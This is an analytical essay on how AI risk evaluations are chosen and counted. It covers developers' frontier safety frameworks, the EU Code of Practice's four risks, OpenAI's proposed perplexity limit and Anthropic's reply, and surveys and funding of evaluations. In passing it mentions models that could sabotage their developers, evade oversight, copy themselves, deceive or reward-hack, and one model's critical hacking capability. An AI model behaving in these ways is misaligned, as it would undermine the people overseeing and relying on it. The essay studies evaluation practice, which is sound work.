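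The latest results have already changed forecasts. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) influenced Lifland's group more than any other report. METR estimated that the pace had doubled, which is close to Anthropic's 2025 threshold of two years of progress in one, although METR may have used a different baseline. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR also warned that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outside forecasters could see the estimate but little of the material behind it, and the certainty trough predicts that people in that position will be too confident.

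METR's tests of public models, which anyone can examine more easily, point the same way. But they also show a problem for the next round of tests, which is that the capabilities are "getting harder to measure", a phrase from the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

### Which dangers the companies list

The companies revise their frameworks often, so the table gives the date of each version it describes.

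| Danger | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Anthropic (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons of mass destruction | Thresholds for biological and chemical; nuclear and radiological under study | Threshold for all four | Thresholds for chemical and biological |
| Cyberattacks | Threshold | Threshold | No formal threshold |
| Automated AI research | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
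| Persuasion or manipulation | Removed | Threshold | No threshold |
| Models that act against their developers | Under study | Early approach, still exploratory | Threshold for opportunities to commit serious sabotage |

Self-copying, the danger METR tested first, has become less prominent. Anthropic's original policy treated a model's ability to survive and replicate by itself as a reason for stricter safeguards. In October 2024, Anthropic made this capability a checkpoint that would lead only to more testing, and gave automated research its own threshold. OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025, when it split up its "model autonomy" category. It kept a threshold for self-improvement and moved self-copying to a list of research topics.

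OpenAI announced five conditions that a danger must meet to get a threshold. The danger must be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI counted a harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Because a danger must be measurable, one that nobody knows how to test for cannot get a threshold, however severe it might be.

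Persuasion, one of four categories in OpenAI's 2023 framework, did not meet the new conditions. In 2024 it was the only category in which GPT-4o scored "medium" instead of "low". OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, and that it would deal with persuasion through rules for its models' behavior, limits on using its products for political campaigns and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

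Five months later, in September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation. It covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings, in ways that would likely cause severe harm. The company said the addition built on its research into how generative AI manipulates people.

The companies disagreed about what belongs in a framework for severe harm. Different forecasts cannot easily explain these opposite decisions, because both companies expect AGI and both were testing for automated research. OpenAI's conditions suit a sudden disaster, such as an epidemic. Manipulation would more likely work through millions of conversations than through one catastrophic event, and people might repair some of the damage. But an election result would be very hard to undo, so OpenAI could have used its own conditions to argue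 for keeping persuasion in its framework.

In February 2026, Anthropic separated what it would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do, and gave up its commitment to hold back on its own if its safeguards were not ready. The company argued that the evidence about thresholds had often been ambiguous, and that a careful developer who stopped alone might leave the lead to less careful ones. So a developer can keep testing for a danger even after weakening its promised response.

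### Four risks in a European code

The European Union has gone further than the companies by giving developers a common list. Its AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet these duties. Developers who sign must always assess four risks:

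- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model;
- cyber offence;
- harmful manipulation.

The first draft of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, in November 2024, listed six systemic risks, including automated AI research and large-scale discrimination. By the third draft, in March 2025, discrimination had moved to a list of risks that developers could choose to consider. Civil-society groups objected, as did several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act. The final Code requires developers to look for other systemic risks beyond the four it specifies, including risks to fundamental rights such as privacy and equal treatment. But each developer decides whether any of these is serious enough to test in the same way as the four.

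The dispute is partly about the word "systemic". The AI Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models, but discrimination does not require an advanced model. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, think this misunderstands the term. In finance, where it comes from, a risk is systemic when one failure spreads through connected institutions. If many employers, lenders and content moderators rely on the same biased model, its errors affect all of them at once, even if the model is not among the most advanced. They prefer the EU's Digital Services Act, which selects online platforms by reach, starting at 45 million monthly users in the EU, and lists harm to fundamental rights as a category of systemic risk.

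Defenders of the short list can reply that the AI Act covers discrimination elsewhere, in its rules for "high-risk" systems, which apply to specific uses such as deciding who gets a school place. Bias is often easier to judge in a specific use than in a general-purpose model, so this division of labour is reasonable in principle. However, *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that the EU has postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, so for now only the general-purpose side is in place. The paper adds that AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, do not necessarily count as high-risk.

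### Results as publicity

Test results reach many more people than those who decide whether to release a model. Grill (2024), in *Constructing Capabilities*, draws on the sociology of expectations to argue that tests are also performances, which companies use to win attention, legitimacy and investment. When Google launched Gemini Ultra in December 2023, it presented a score of 90% on a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects as the model's "general" capability, next to 86.4% for OpenAI's rival model. Such performances can also go wrong, as when Google's market value fell by about $100 billion in a day after its chatbot Bard made a mistake in a demonstration.

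Grill's examples are mostly tests of useful skills, but alarming results can work as advertisements too. *The AI Eval Political Economy* argues that a model's skill at scheming or hacking suggests to investors that its developer is making progress toward AGI. Journalists like such findings as well. A headline that a model "could" deceive its users works almost as well if the model does so in 1% of trials as in 50%, so evaluators get little public reward for measuring how often it happens. The essay predicts that this will favour dramatic capability tests over studies of what models tend to do. It also warns that people will learn to ignore alarming results if companies keep releasing the models anyway.

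The essay argues from incentives and does not count headlines or compare the tests evaluators ran with those they publicised. Companies also have reasons to dislike alarming results, which can delay a product or draw a regulator's attention. A score can be correct even if it serves as advertising, and Gemini Ultra did answer the exam questions that Google announced.

### Perplexity as a limit on capability

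In November 2026 OpenAI published a measurement and proposed using it to set limits for the whole industry. Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge body of text. In reinforcement learning, it then practises tasks such as solving problems and writing code, and the training rewards success. Perplexity measures how well the first stage went. For a text of *N* tokens, evaluators calculate

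log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>),

where *p*(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>) is the probability the model gave to the *i*-th token after seeing all the earlier ones. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as unsure, on average, as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower is better, and researchers also call the log-perplexity the pretraining loss.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most of what AI systems can do comes from prediction, so progress in prediction is the key to understanding progress in AI. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists his main figures: GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99, GPT-4 had about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects more "transformative capabilities" between 0.68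 and 0.7.

METR estimated a trend from these measurements within two days. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined OpenAI's figures for 13 models, all measured on the same sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Getting from 0.76 to the middle of Pachocki's range would take about three years at the old rate and between five and six months at the new one.

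Such a calculation may be unreliable. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspected the curve's shape might be an artefact of measurement, and that OpenAI acknowledged how little test data it had. Mowshowitz thinks the acceleration is probably real, but he also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who observed that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. An evaluator can therefore extend the line to 0.69 without knowing what a model at that level will be able to do.

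Pachocki wanted developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each one only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

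A perplexity limit goes directly from an expectation to a number, with no threat model or named capability in between. The EU's computing threshold is similar, and both use general strength as a sign of danger. A perplexity limit could catch a danger nobody has thought of, but an evaluator who finds a model over the limit learns nothing about what the model might do wrong. Pachocki himself listed this distance from practical evaluations as a weakness.

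Kaplan replied on 4 December. He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's loss curve, but objected to basing a limit on perplexity. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), sets out his three objections.

Perplexity does not capture what a model learns from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, against o3's 149. A perplexity limit would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 first, although it was the weaker model. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) highlights GPT-4o and o3, whose losses were also roughly equal although their scores differed by 22 points.

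Kaplan's second objection is that companies could easily cheat by changing their training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never produced the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would assign zero probability to every word containing a Z. Auditors would notice that trick at once, but they might miss subtler ones.

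The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic trains its models on tasks in thousands of environments, and it has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents.

The figures for GPT-4.5 and o3 are a very good reason not to use perplexity alone. But Pachocki had also proposed "other measurements" and warned that perplexity misses advances outside pretraining, so the two men disagree less on this point than it first appears. Larsen and colleagues would still welcome a perplexity limit, and they treat the gap as a reason to add others. Kaplan's third objection is harder to answer that way, because it implies that a partial limit could make things worse. Larsen and colleagues admit that a partial limit could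 crowd out better measures, but think the benefit of any working standard would probably outweigh that harm. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit holds, then use them all at once when it ends.

Kaplan suggested tracking three more things: how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic was already measuring the last of these, and its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures for how much of the company's research AI performs. So each company had recommended something it was already measuring. That makes the proposals practical, but it is also a reason to want someone other than the companies to choose what is tracked.

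### When a test disappoints

Tests don't always confirm the fears of the people who design them. One example bears on automated research. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial to measure how AI tools affected the speed of experienced programmers. It recruited 16 open-source developers, who brought 246 real tasks from projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. The developers expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and experts in economics and machine learning predicted savings of nearly 40%.

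In July 2025, METR published a study in which developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they used AI. Many METR staff worried that AI would soon accelerate its own development, and METR published the result even though it gave them a reason to worry less. After finishing the tasks, the developers still believed that AI had made them about 20% faster. Their mistake is a reason to be careful with surveys in which a company's employees estimate how much its models help them.

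The trial covered a small group working on code they already knew, with the tools of early 2025, so it could not rule out that AI would speed up research later. METR kept testing, and sixteen months afterwards it reported the acceleration at Anthropic. It also tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, but some developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for a study.

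## Which risks do evaluators test today?

The companies' frameworks don't show how much testing anyone does, and most evaluators have no framework. Researchers have studied what evaluators test in practice by counting the results that developers publish with their models, the questions in popular benchmarks, and the papers that companies and universities write. The counts seem to contradict each other. Bias is the second most tested risk in one count, but two thirds of the developers' reports in another contain nothing about it.

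In 2024, Rauh, Marchal and colleagues published one of the first large counts of safety evaluations, *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, which covered more than 200. Few of these evaluations covered images, audio or video, and several known risks had hardly any evaluations. Most evaluators had tested a model on its own, without studying its users or wider effects on society. But a count like this gives a test that every developer runs the same weight as one that nobody uses again. Later surveys came closer to measuring what developers do.

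### Social impacts in developers' reports

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues examined 186 reports that developers published when releasing models, and graded how well each report covered seven social impacts. A report scored 0 for an impact it left out, 1 for a vague statement that the developer checks for the problem, and 2 for a concrete result, such as a score on a named benchmark. It scored 3 if it also explained the test well enough for readers to understand the result. The rules for costs were slightly different, so that a developer could earn a point for stating what hardware it had used.

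Reuel and colleagues also graded 248 sources that came out after the models were released, mostly peer-reviewed papers and public leaderboards from outside the companies. They searched from July to October 2025 and conducted ten interviews with people who build or test models. Sixteen volunteers did the grading. When two of them graded the same item, they gave identical scores 85% of the time.

The table gives figures from the version published in 2026 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

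| Social impact | Release reports with nothing on it | Third-party results found |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% | 465 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | 1,388 |
| Unequal performance for different groups | 65% | 386 |
| Environmental costs | 59% | 154 |
| Privacy | 83% | 162 |
| Financial costs | 54% | 164 |
| Working conditions of data labellers and moderators | 92% | 0 |

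Outside researchers often cover the same subjects as developers and leave some of the same gaps. About half of the third-party results concern sensitive content, the subject developers also cover most often. Almost nobody reports on the people who label training data and screen disturbing material, because outsiders can't learn much about their pay and conditions unless the developer discloses them.

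On average, first-party results scored 0.77 out of 3 and third-party results 2.64. (The first version of the survey gave 0.72 and 2.62.) The gap is probably real, but this comparison exaggerates it. A release report got a zero for every impact it left out, whereas outside evaluators were scored only on the impacts they studied, so a paper on bias lost no points for leaving out carbon emissions. Reuel and colleagues also accepted only peer-reviewed papers, and a paper that doesn't explain its method is unlikely to pass review.

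Their tables allow a fairer comparison. The release reports alone average about 0.56, so the 0.77 figure appears to include fuller results that developers published later. Without the zeros, the release reports average about 1.7, which is still below the outside researchers' 2.64. Developers who say something about an impact therefore tend to give a result with little explanation, but the bigger problem is how often they say nothing.

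Release reports also became thinner over time. The average fell from 1.25 for the four models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.28 for the 22 models released in the second quarter of 2025. It rose to 0.66 the next quarter. The average for bias more than tripled in that quarter, from 0.32 to 1.09, while the average for environmental costs fell further. However, only 11 models came out that quarter, and these averages depend heavily on which companies release models.

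Comparing each company with its own past is more informative. Meta described its bias tests in detail for its early models, including Llama 1 and Llama 2, but only vaguely for its most recent release in the survey. Reuel and colleagues found similar declines at Google and Anthropic. This is fairly good evidence that some large developers now publish less about social impacts than they used to, but weaker evidence that they test less, since a company can run a test without publishing the result. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes public reports of safety evaluations as lacking detail and comprehensiveness. Results can also come late, as when OpenAI published its first fairness results for GPT-3.5 a year and a half after releasing the model.

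Among the best-known developers, Google averaged 1.30, Meta 1.18, OpenAI 0.74 and Anthropic 0.51, while xAI scored zero on everything. Anthropic publishes a lot about safety, but its average was low partly because it reported nothing on environmental impact or labour. Its tests for weapons, cyberattacks and automated research did not count towards its score because the survey had no category for them.

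Reuel and colleagues found joint reports by developers and outside testers such as METR, Britain's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. They excluded these because the reports dealt with subjects such as biological security. That was a sensible limit for a survey of social impacts, but it means the survey has figures only for tests of present harms. Showing that tests for future dangers have displaced tests for present harms would require figures for both.

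The grades also measure how fully a developer described a test, not how good the test was. A developer that explained a poor bias test in full would get a higher grade (3) than one that ran an excellent test but published only the score (2).

### Questions in public benchmarks

In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) counted benchmark questions and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. The EU's Code of Practice (CoP) names 13 capabilities and 9 propensities that developers should consider when they assess systemic risks. Prandi and colleagues wanted to know how many of these are tested by commonly used benchmarks.

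Prandi and colleagues began with 23 benchmarks that appeared in documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google. They dropped those that only measured skills such as coding and arithmetic, kept five, and added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of 2,500 very difficult questions written by experts. The six benchmarks have 194,955 questions in total. Human experts labelled a sample of 597, and Prandi's team used these labels to choose an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label the rest. It agreed well with the experts, scoring 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

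Hallucination, a model's tendency to state false things as fact, was the most tested risk, with 104,640 questions. Discriminatory bias had 56,249. Only 31 questions tested for skill at cyberattacks, 17 for knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and 5 for autonomy. None tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or carry out AI research.

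The survey's headline figure is that hallucination accounts for 61.6% of the relevant questions. This is the average of the percentages for six benchmarks, so TruthfulQA, which has 790 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, counts as much as an exam with more than a hundred thousand. Across all the questions together, about 54% have the hallucination label. A question can have several labels, so the shares for different risks add up to more than 100%.

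Two benchmarks supply about 89% of the questions. MMLU, the exam that Google used to promote Gemini Ultra, supplies 59%, and BBQ, a test of social bias, supplies 30%. A typical BBQ question describes two people in an ambiguous situation and asks which of them did something, to see whether the model relies on a stereotype. BBQ accounts for 96% of the questions on bias.

MMLU adds to the hallucination count mostly because of how the survey labelled its questions. They cover subjects such as law and chemistry, and the survey treated a wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that this confuses not knowing something with making something up.

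The survey's count of 115,700 MMLU questions is also misleading. It covers the exam's full public download, including about 100,000 extra questions for training models. Developers report their scores on a part with only about 14,000 questions. If Prandi and colleagues had counted only that part, BBQ would have been the largest of the six benchmarks, and bias would probably have overtaken hallucination as the most tested risk without any change in the tests developers ran.

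The labels for Humanity's Last Exam were also odd. The AI model labelled 1,852 of the exam's questions as tests of hallucination and the same number as tests of a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, which an exam in academic subjects seems unlikely to test. The matching totals suggest that the model gave both labels to the same questions, perhaps because they were difficult or concerned advanced science. A labelling model can make mistakes like this in one small benchmark even when it agrees well with human experts on average.

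Prandi and colleagues then grouped the labels under the Code's four mandatory risks. Harmful manipulation made up 88.2% of the collection, weapons 1.7%, cyber offence 0.8% and loss of control 0.4%. The manipulation figure is so high because it includes every question about hallucination and bias. Only 642 questions tested whether a model could manipulate, persuade or deceive, so tests of manipulation were scarce too.

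The zeros for oversight, self-copying and AI research are more reliable, because a few labelling errors would hardly change them. But they mostly show that exam questions are poorly suited to testing such dangers. A multiple-choice question can't reveal whether a model could copy itself to another computer, so an evaluator has to let the model try in a closed-off environment. METR had already published tests of this kind in RE-Bench. The survey left these out, and it also omitted a set of biological-risk questions from the non-profit SecureBio, which its own review had found in use at OpenAI and Anthropic.

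Prandi and colleagues knew about the private work of METR and Apollo Research, but argued that it was not part of a standard system the public could check, and that companies could not show they were following the Code with public benchmarks alone. This is a reasonable complaint about public evidence, but it does not support their broader claim that developers are "flying blind" about dangerous capabilities, since some of the same developers were testing for them in other ways.

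Public benchmarks for these risks exist. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026), Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues sorted 19 of them under the Code's four risks and ran 1,188 of their items on 18 models. Their collection shows that *Bench-2-CoP* found almost no questions about weapons or loss of control partly because of which six benchmarks it examined. It doesn't show how common such benchmarks are, because Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues chose the ones they thought gave the clearest evidence about each risk.

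Their dashboard also lets readers decide how much capability should matter. It combines a model's safety score *s*, which measures how it behaves when a request or situation invites harm, with its score *c* on a general index of capability:

overall score = *s*<sup>1−*w*</sup> × (100 − *c*)<sup>*w*</sup>.

The reader sets *w*, the weight on capability. At 0, the score depends only on the model's behavior, and at 1, it depends only on capability, with more capable models scoring worse. Models can rank very differently at these two settings. Someone who expects capable models to become dangerous however well they behave today would choose a high *w*, but no one can tell from the benchmarks alone whether that choice is right.

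### Research papers

For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities. With the help of an AI model, they classified 1,178 of these as research on safety and reliability. They divided credit for the many papers with authors from several institutions. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, for example, the company got credit for half a paper.

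Corporate safety research concentrated on alignment (training models to behave as people intend) and on testing models before release. Work on ethics and bias came mainly from universities. Strauss and colleagues then searched titles and abstracts for words connected with high-stakes uses and problems, such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. These appeared in only 4% of corporate papers and 6% of academic ones.

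These are percentages of all the papers on generative AI, not just the 1,178 on safety. After credit was divided, companies had 67 matching papers out of 1,527 and universities had 217 out of 3,578. Low percentages were expected, because most papers on generative AI are about making models work better. Companies devoted a slightly larger share of their papers to safety and reliability than universities did, at 16% against 12%.

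Companies published about 8 papers on misinformation in five years, while the universities published 53. On how models influence people's behavior, companies published 6 and the universities 16, and none of those papers dealt with addiction to chatbots or relationships with them. These counts come from a keyword search, which can miss papers that use different words, but it would have to miss a great many to change the overall pattern.

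The search terms don't separate present harms from future dangers very well, though. The group on behavior included "reward hacking", in which a model scores well without doing what people wanted. Strauss and colleagues counted this as a problem of AI in use, but it can also be a future danger, and people who worry about losing control of advanced AI study it closely.

The survey also excluded system cards, so it does not count OpenAI's persuasion test of GPT-4o, for example. It is therefore a better guide to what companies choose to study and publish as research than to what they test. What they publish still matters, since the 1,527 corporate papers had about 120,000 citations, compared with about 79,000 for the 3,578 academic papers.

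Strauss and colleagues also used two AI models to estimate what share of the papers on testing dealt seriously with what happens after release. The estimates ranged from 15% to 35%, with many papers left unclassified. The proportions were roughly the same for company and university papers. If these estimates are right, the neglect of AI in everyday use is partly a habit of the whole field.

Strauss and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version, based on the same sample, in the journal *IEEE Access* in 2026. They add in the abstract that commercial pressure and concern about existential risk have taken precedence over problems such as bias. That may be true, but a count of papers can't show why people wrote them.

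### Why the surveys seem to disagree

The three surveys use different units, and each leaves out something that would change the answer.

| Survey | What it counts | Sample | Main figure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuel and colleagues | How fully reports describe seven social impacts | 186 release reports and 248 later sources, to October 2025 | Averages of 0.77 (first-party) and 2.64 (third-party) out of 3 | Tests for dangers such as biological weapons; joint reports with METR, Apollo Research and Britain's institute |
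| Prandi and colleagues | Benchmark questions, by risk | 194,955 questions from six benchmarks | An average of 61.6% on hallucination; none on evading oversight, self-copying or AI research | Developers' agent tests, private tests, and coding and mathematics benchmarks |
| Strauss and colleagues | Research papers | 9,439 papers, including 1,178 on safety, to March 2025 | 4% of corporate papers on high-stakes uses and problems | System cards; work at other companies and institutions |

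Suppose a model's system card reports its score on BBQ and nothing else about social impacts. Prandi and colleagues would see a benchmark with 58,492 questions, nearly all about bias. Reuel and colleagues would give the card 2 points for bias and 0 for the other six impacts, an average of 0.29, while Strauss and colleagues would not count it.

Now suppose the same developer pays biologists to spend several weeks testing whether the model could help a novice make a dangerous virus, and reports the result in the same system card. This would be the most expensive test in the card, but none of the three surveys would count it, because it is not one of the six benchmarks, is not a social-impact evaluation, and appears in a system card.

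The data therefore give some support to both complaints but establish neither. Two thirds of the release reports contain nothing about bias, which fits the complaint that evaluators neglect present harms. But Reuel and colleagues did not measure dangerous-capability tests, which might be missing just as often. Many of the 186 reports come from small developers, universities and non-profits that may test for neither bias nor dangerous capabilities.

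The zeros in *Bench-2-CoP* do not by themselves show that evaluators neglect emerging capabilities, because the survey leaves out the agent tests where most work on those capabilities takes place. It also leaves out much of the work on present harms, including the many outside studies of hate speech and unequal performance that Reuel and colleagues found. Its list of capabilities and propensities does not include environmental impact or labour conditions.

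The surveys agree on a few things. Ready-made question sets mostly test knowledge and bias. Developers publish little about privacy and almost nothing about the people who label their data. Universities and companies have both published little research on how chatbots affect their users. These findings are compatible because each concerns a subject that its survey measured directly.

All three surveys are also more than a year old. The most recent search ended in October 2025, before any of today's frontier models came out, so the surveys can't show whether the rebound in the third quarter of 2025 continued.

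### What counts as one test?

System cards are the obvious place to look for newer evidence, but counting the tests in them is harder than it sounds. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, built a system for tracking published results that covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 scores. They found that a single benchmark name could refer to many different measurements, so they recorded each score at up to five levels:

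1. The family of related benchmarks, such as all versions of the mathematics test MATH.
2. The composite index, if a testing organisation has combined several benchmarks into one.
3. The individual benchmark, such as a 500-question version of MATH.
4. The part of the benchmark, such as its advanced questions.
5. The scoring rule, such as the percentage of correct answers.

Evaluators will get a much smaller number if they count families of related tests than if they count every part of each family. BBQ could count as one test of bias or as nine, since it covers nine characteristics such as race and gender. If an evaluator counts BBQ as nine tests but a cyberattack exercise that took a month to build as one, bias will seem to get most of the attention.

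Repeated tests are also hard to count. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. When several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than 5% in about half of the cases. Two organisations that claim to have run the same test may therefore have run it rather differently, and it isn't obvious whether to count their work as one test or two.

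The system cards of autumn 2026 raise the same difficulties. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 1 September covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which share one underlying model, but Fable has additional safeguards against some high-risk tasks in biology and cybersecurity. If Anthropic runs a cyberattack test on both, that is two tests if we count by model but one if we count by task. The second run is still useful because it can show whether the safeguards work.

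OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra changed after publication. On 22 September, OpenAI (2026) noted that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations and added results for the new versions in an appendix. A week later it added another appendix about "dots", always-on agents that run on the model. Counting every set of results as a separate test would give a higher total at the end of September than at the beginning, even if OpenAI was testing for the same risks.

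A workable rule would be to count each combination of a risk, a task and a scoring method as one test, regardless of how many questions the task has or how many versions of the model the developer runs it on. BBQ would be one test of bias, and Anthropic's training speed-up task would be one test of automated AI research. An updated alignment evaluation would be a new test only if OpenAI had changed the task or the scoring.

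Even this rule would miss important evidence. Anthropic polled employees about Claude Opus 4.5 and relied on the poll in judging the model, but the poll would not count as a test because it has no task for the model and no score.

The order in which a company's documents present risks is easier to observe than how much it tests each one, but that order may reflect the results rather than the amount of testing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra lists cyberattacks first among its most important safety points. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "critical" threshold for this danger. With the right tools and access, it could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had good reason to put that result first, however much of its testing concerned cyberattacks. A bias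 test with an unremarkable result would probably have appeared much further down, even if it had taken just as long to run.

Working hours and money would be better measures of evaluators' effort than the number of tests, but none of the surveys recorded either. RE-Bench has seven tasks and BBQ has 58,492 questions, but METR had to find human experts to spend hours on each RE-Bench task before it could judge how well the AI agents had done.

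## Do expectations decide what is tested, or do money, politics and ease of measurement?

METR chose to test automated research with RE-Bench rather than, say, bias. Expectations caused that choice only if METR would have chosen differently had it expected a different future, with the same budget, methods and government. Nobody can observe that alternative, and the number of hours METR spent on RE-Bench would not explain the choice, so the evidence has to come from funders' documents, interviews and the dates on which testing changed.

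If a foundation pays for a test because it expects transformative AI, the money is how that expectation takes effect. Money is a rival explanation only if the funder has another reason to pay, such as selling a product.

### A forecast with a budget

In November 2023 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) asked for proposals to build benchmarks for AI agents. Karnofsky had defined transformative AI for the same funder seven years earlier. Its call opened with some experts' forecast that agents would outperform human professionals at virtually all tasks within five to twenty years. The funder offered between $300,000 and $3 million for tests that could show whether and when agents would be able to replace people in large professions, destroy billions of dollars or kill thousands of people, or greatly speed up research, especially AI research.

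Open Philanthropy also said it would not fund tests of ethics or fairness, tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests, or randomised trials of AI's effects on real work. The last exclusion would have made METR's later trial with programmers ineligible.

In its call, Open Philanthropy set out the sceptics' view as well as the forecast. It wanted tasks so realistic and difficult that a high score would worry a sceptic and a low score would reassure someone who feared a catastrophe. But it assumed that the disagreement between these two groups was the one most worth settling. A funder who expected AI to have a modest effect on a few industries would probably have started with the people already using chatbots.

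By July 2024 the call had paid out $25 million. *Capability evaluations are not on track*, a second call from Coefficient Giving in February 2025, reports that the British and American government institutes used two of the resulting benchmarks, LAB-Bench and Cybench, when they tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. LAB-Bench covers skills such as designing laboratory protocols, and Cybench consists of hacking exercises.

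This is the best evidence that expectations influence testing, because each step from the forecast to the government's test is on record. The grant clearly affected which test officials ran, but they might have tested for hacking without it. They were already worried about hacking and would presumably have found other exercises if Cybench had not existed.

The second call, described in Open Philanthropy's *Improving capability evaluations for AI governance*, was narrower. It offered up to $5 million per grant for benchmarks relevant to global catastrophes, which might threaten billions of lives. It named automated AI research, cyberattacks, the ability to undermine human oversight, and quick mastery of unfamiliar, hostile environments. Anyone who proposed a different capability had to supply a threat model showing how it could lead to catastrophe. Open Philanthropy wanted new benchmarks partly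 because models were getting too good for the older ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already matched or beaten humans in two of LAB-Bench's five categories.

The length of a grant can also influence what evaluators test, whatever the funder expects. The 2023 grants were for six months to two years. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a paper on evaluation in Africa, argues that project grants can pay for a good evaluation but are poorly suited to keeping a team in place to check models after each update. It credits two African organisations, Sunbird and Lelapa, with producing high-quality evaluations on project funding. Kenya's AI safety institute has a permanent team and a mandate of several years, but no public record shows that it has its own computing power. Short grants probably favour benchmarks over studies that follow users for years.

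### Who pays for outside tests?

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation behind it and that organisation's funders. Developers did 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves, leaving about 166 for everyone else. The same few outside evaluators appear in several developers' cards, and some of them take money from developers whose models they help to evaluate. Most of the outside funding that the study could trace came from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources. This funding was more concentrated than it would have been if funders had picked evaluators at random.

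Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because a field with few skilled evaluators would have concentrated funding even if every funder chose the most competent applicant. The study also depends on what evaluators and funders disclose. A map of funding shows who paid for the tests that exist, but the causal question also covers proposals that funders rejected and proposals that nobody wrote.

Outside funders may matter more than the figure of 68% suggests, even though developers pay for their own testing. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* points out that developing an evaluation and conducting it are different jobs, although the boundary sometimes blurs. A company's employees can run a benchmark that a philanthropist paid someone else to build. If the funding study counted such a test as internal, it understated the influence of outside money.

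### Colleagues, forums and prizes

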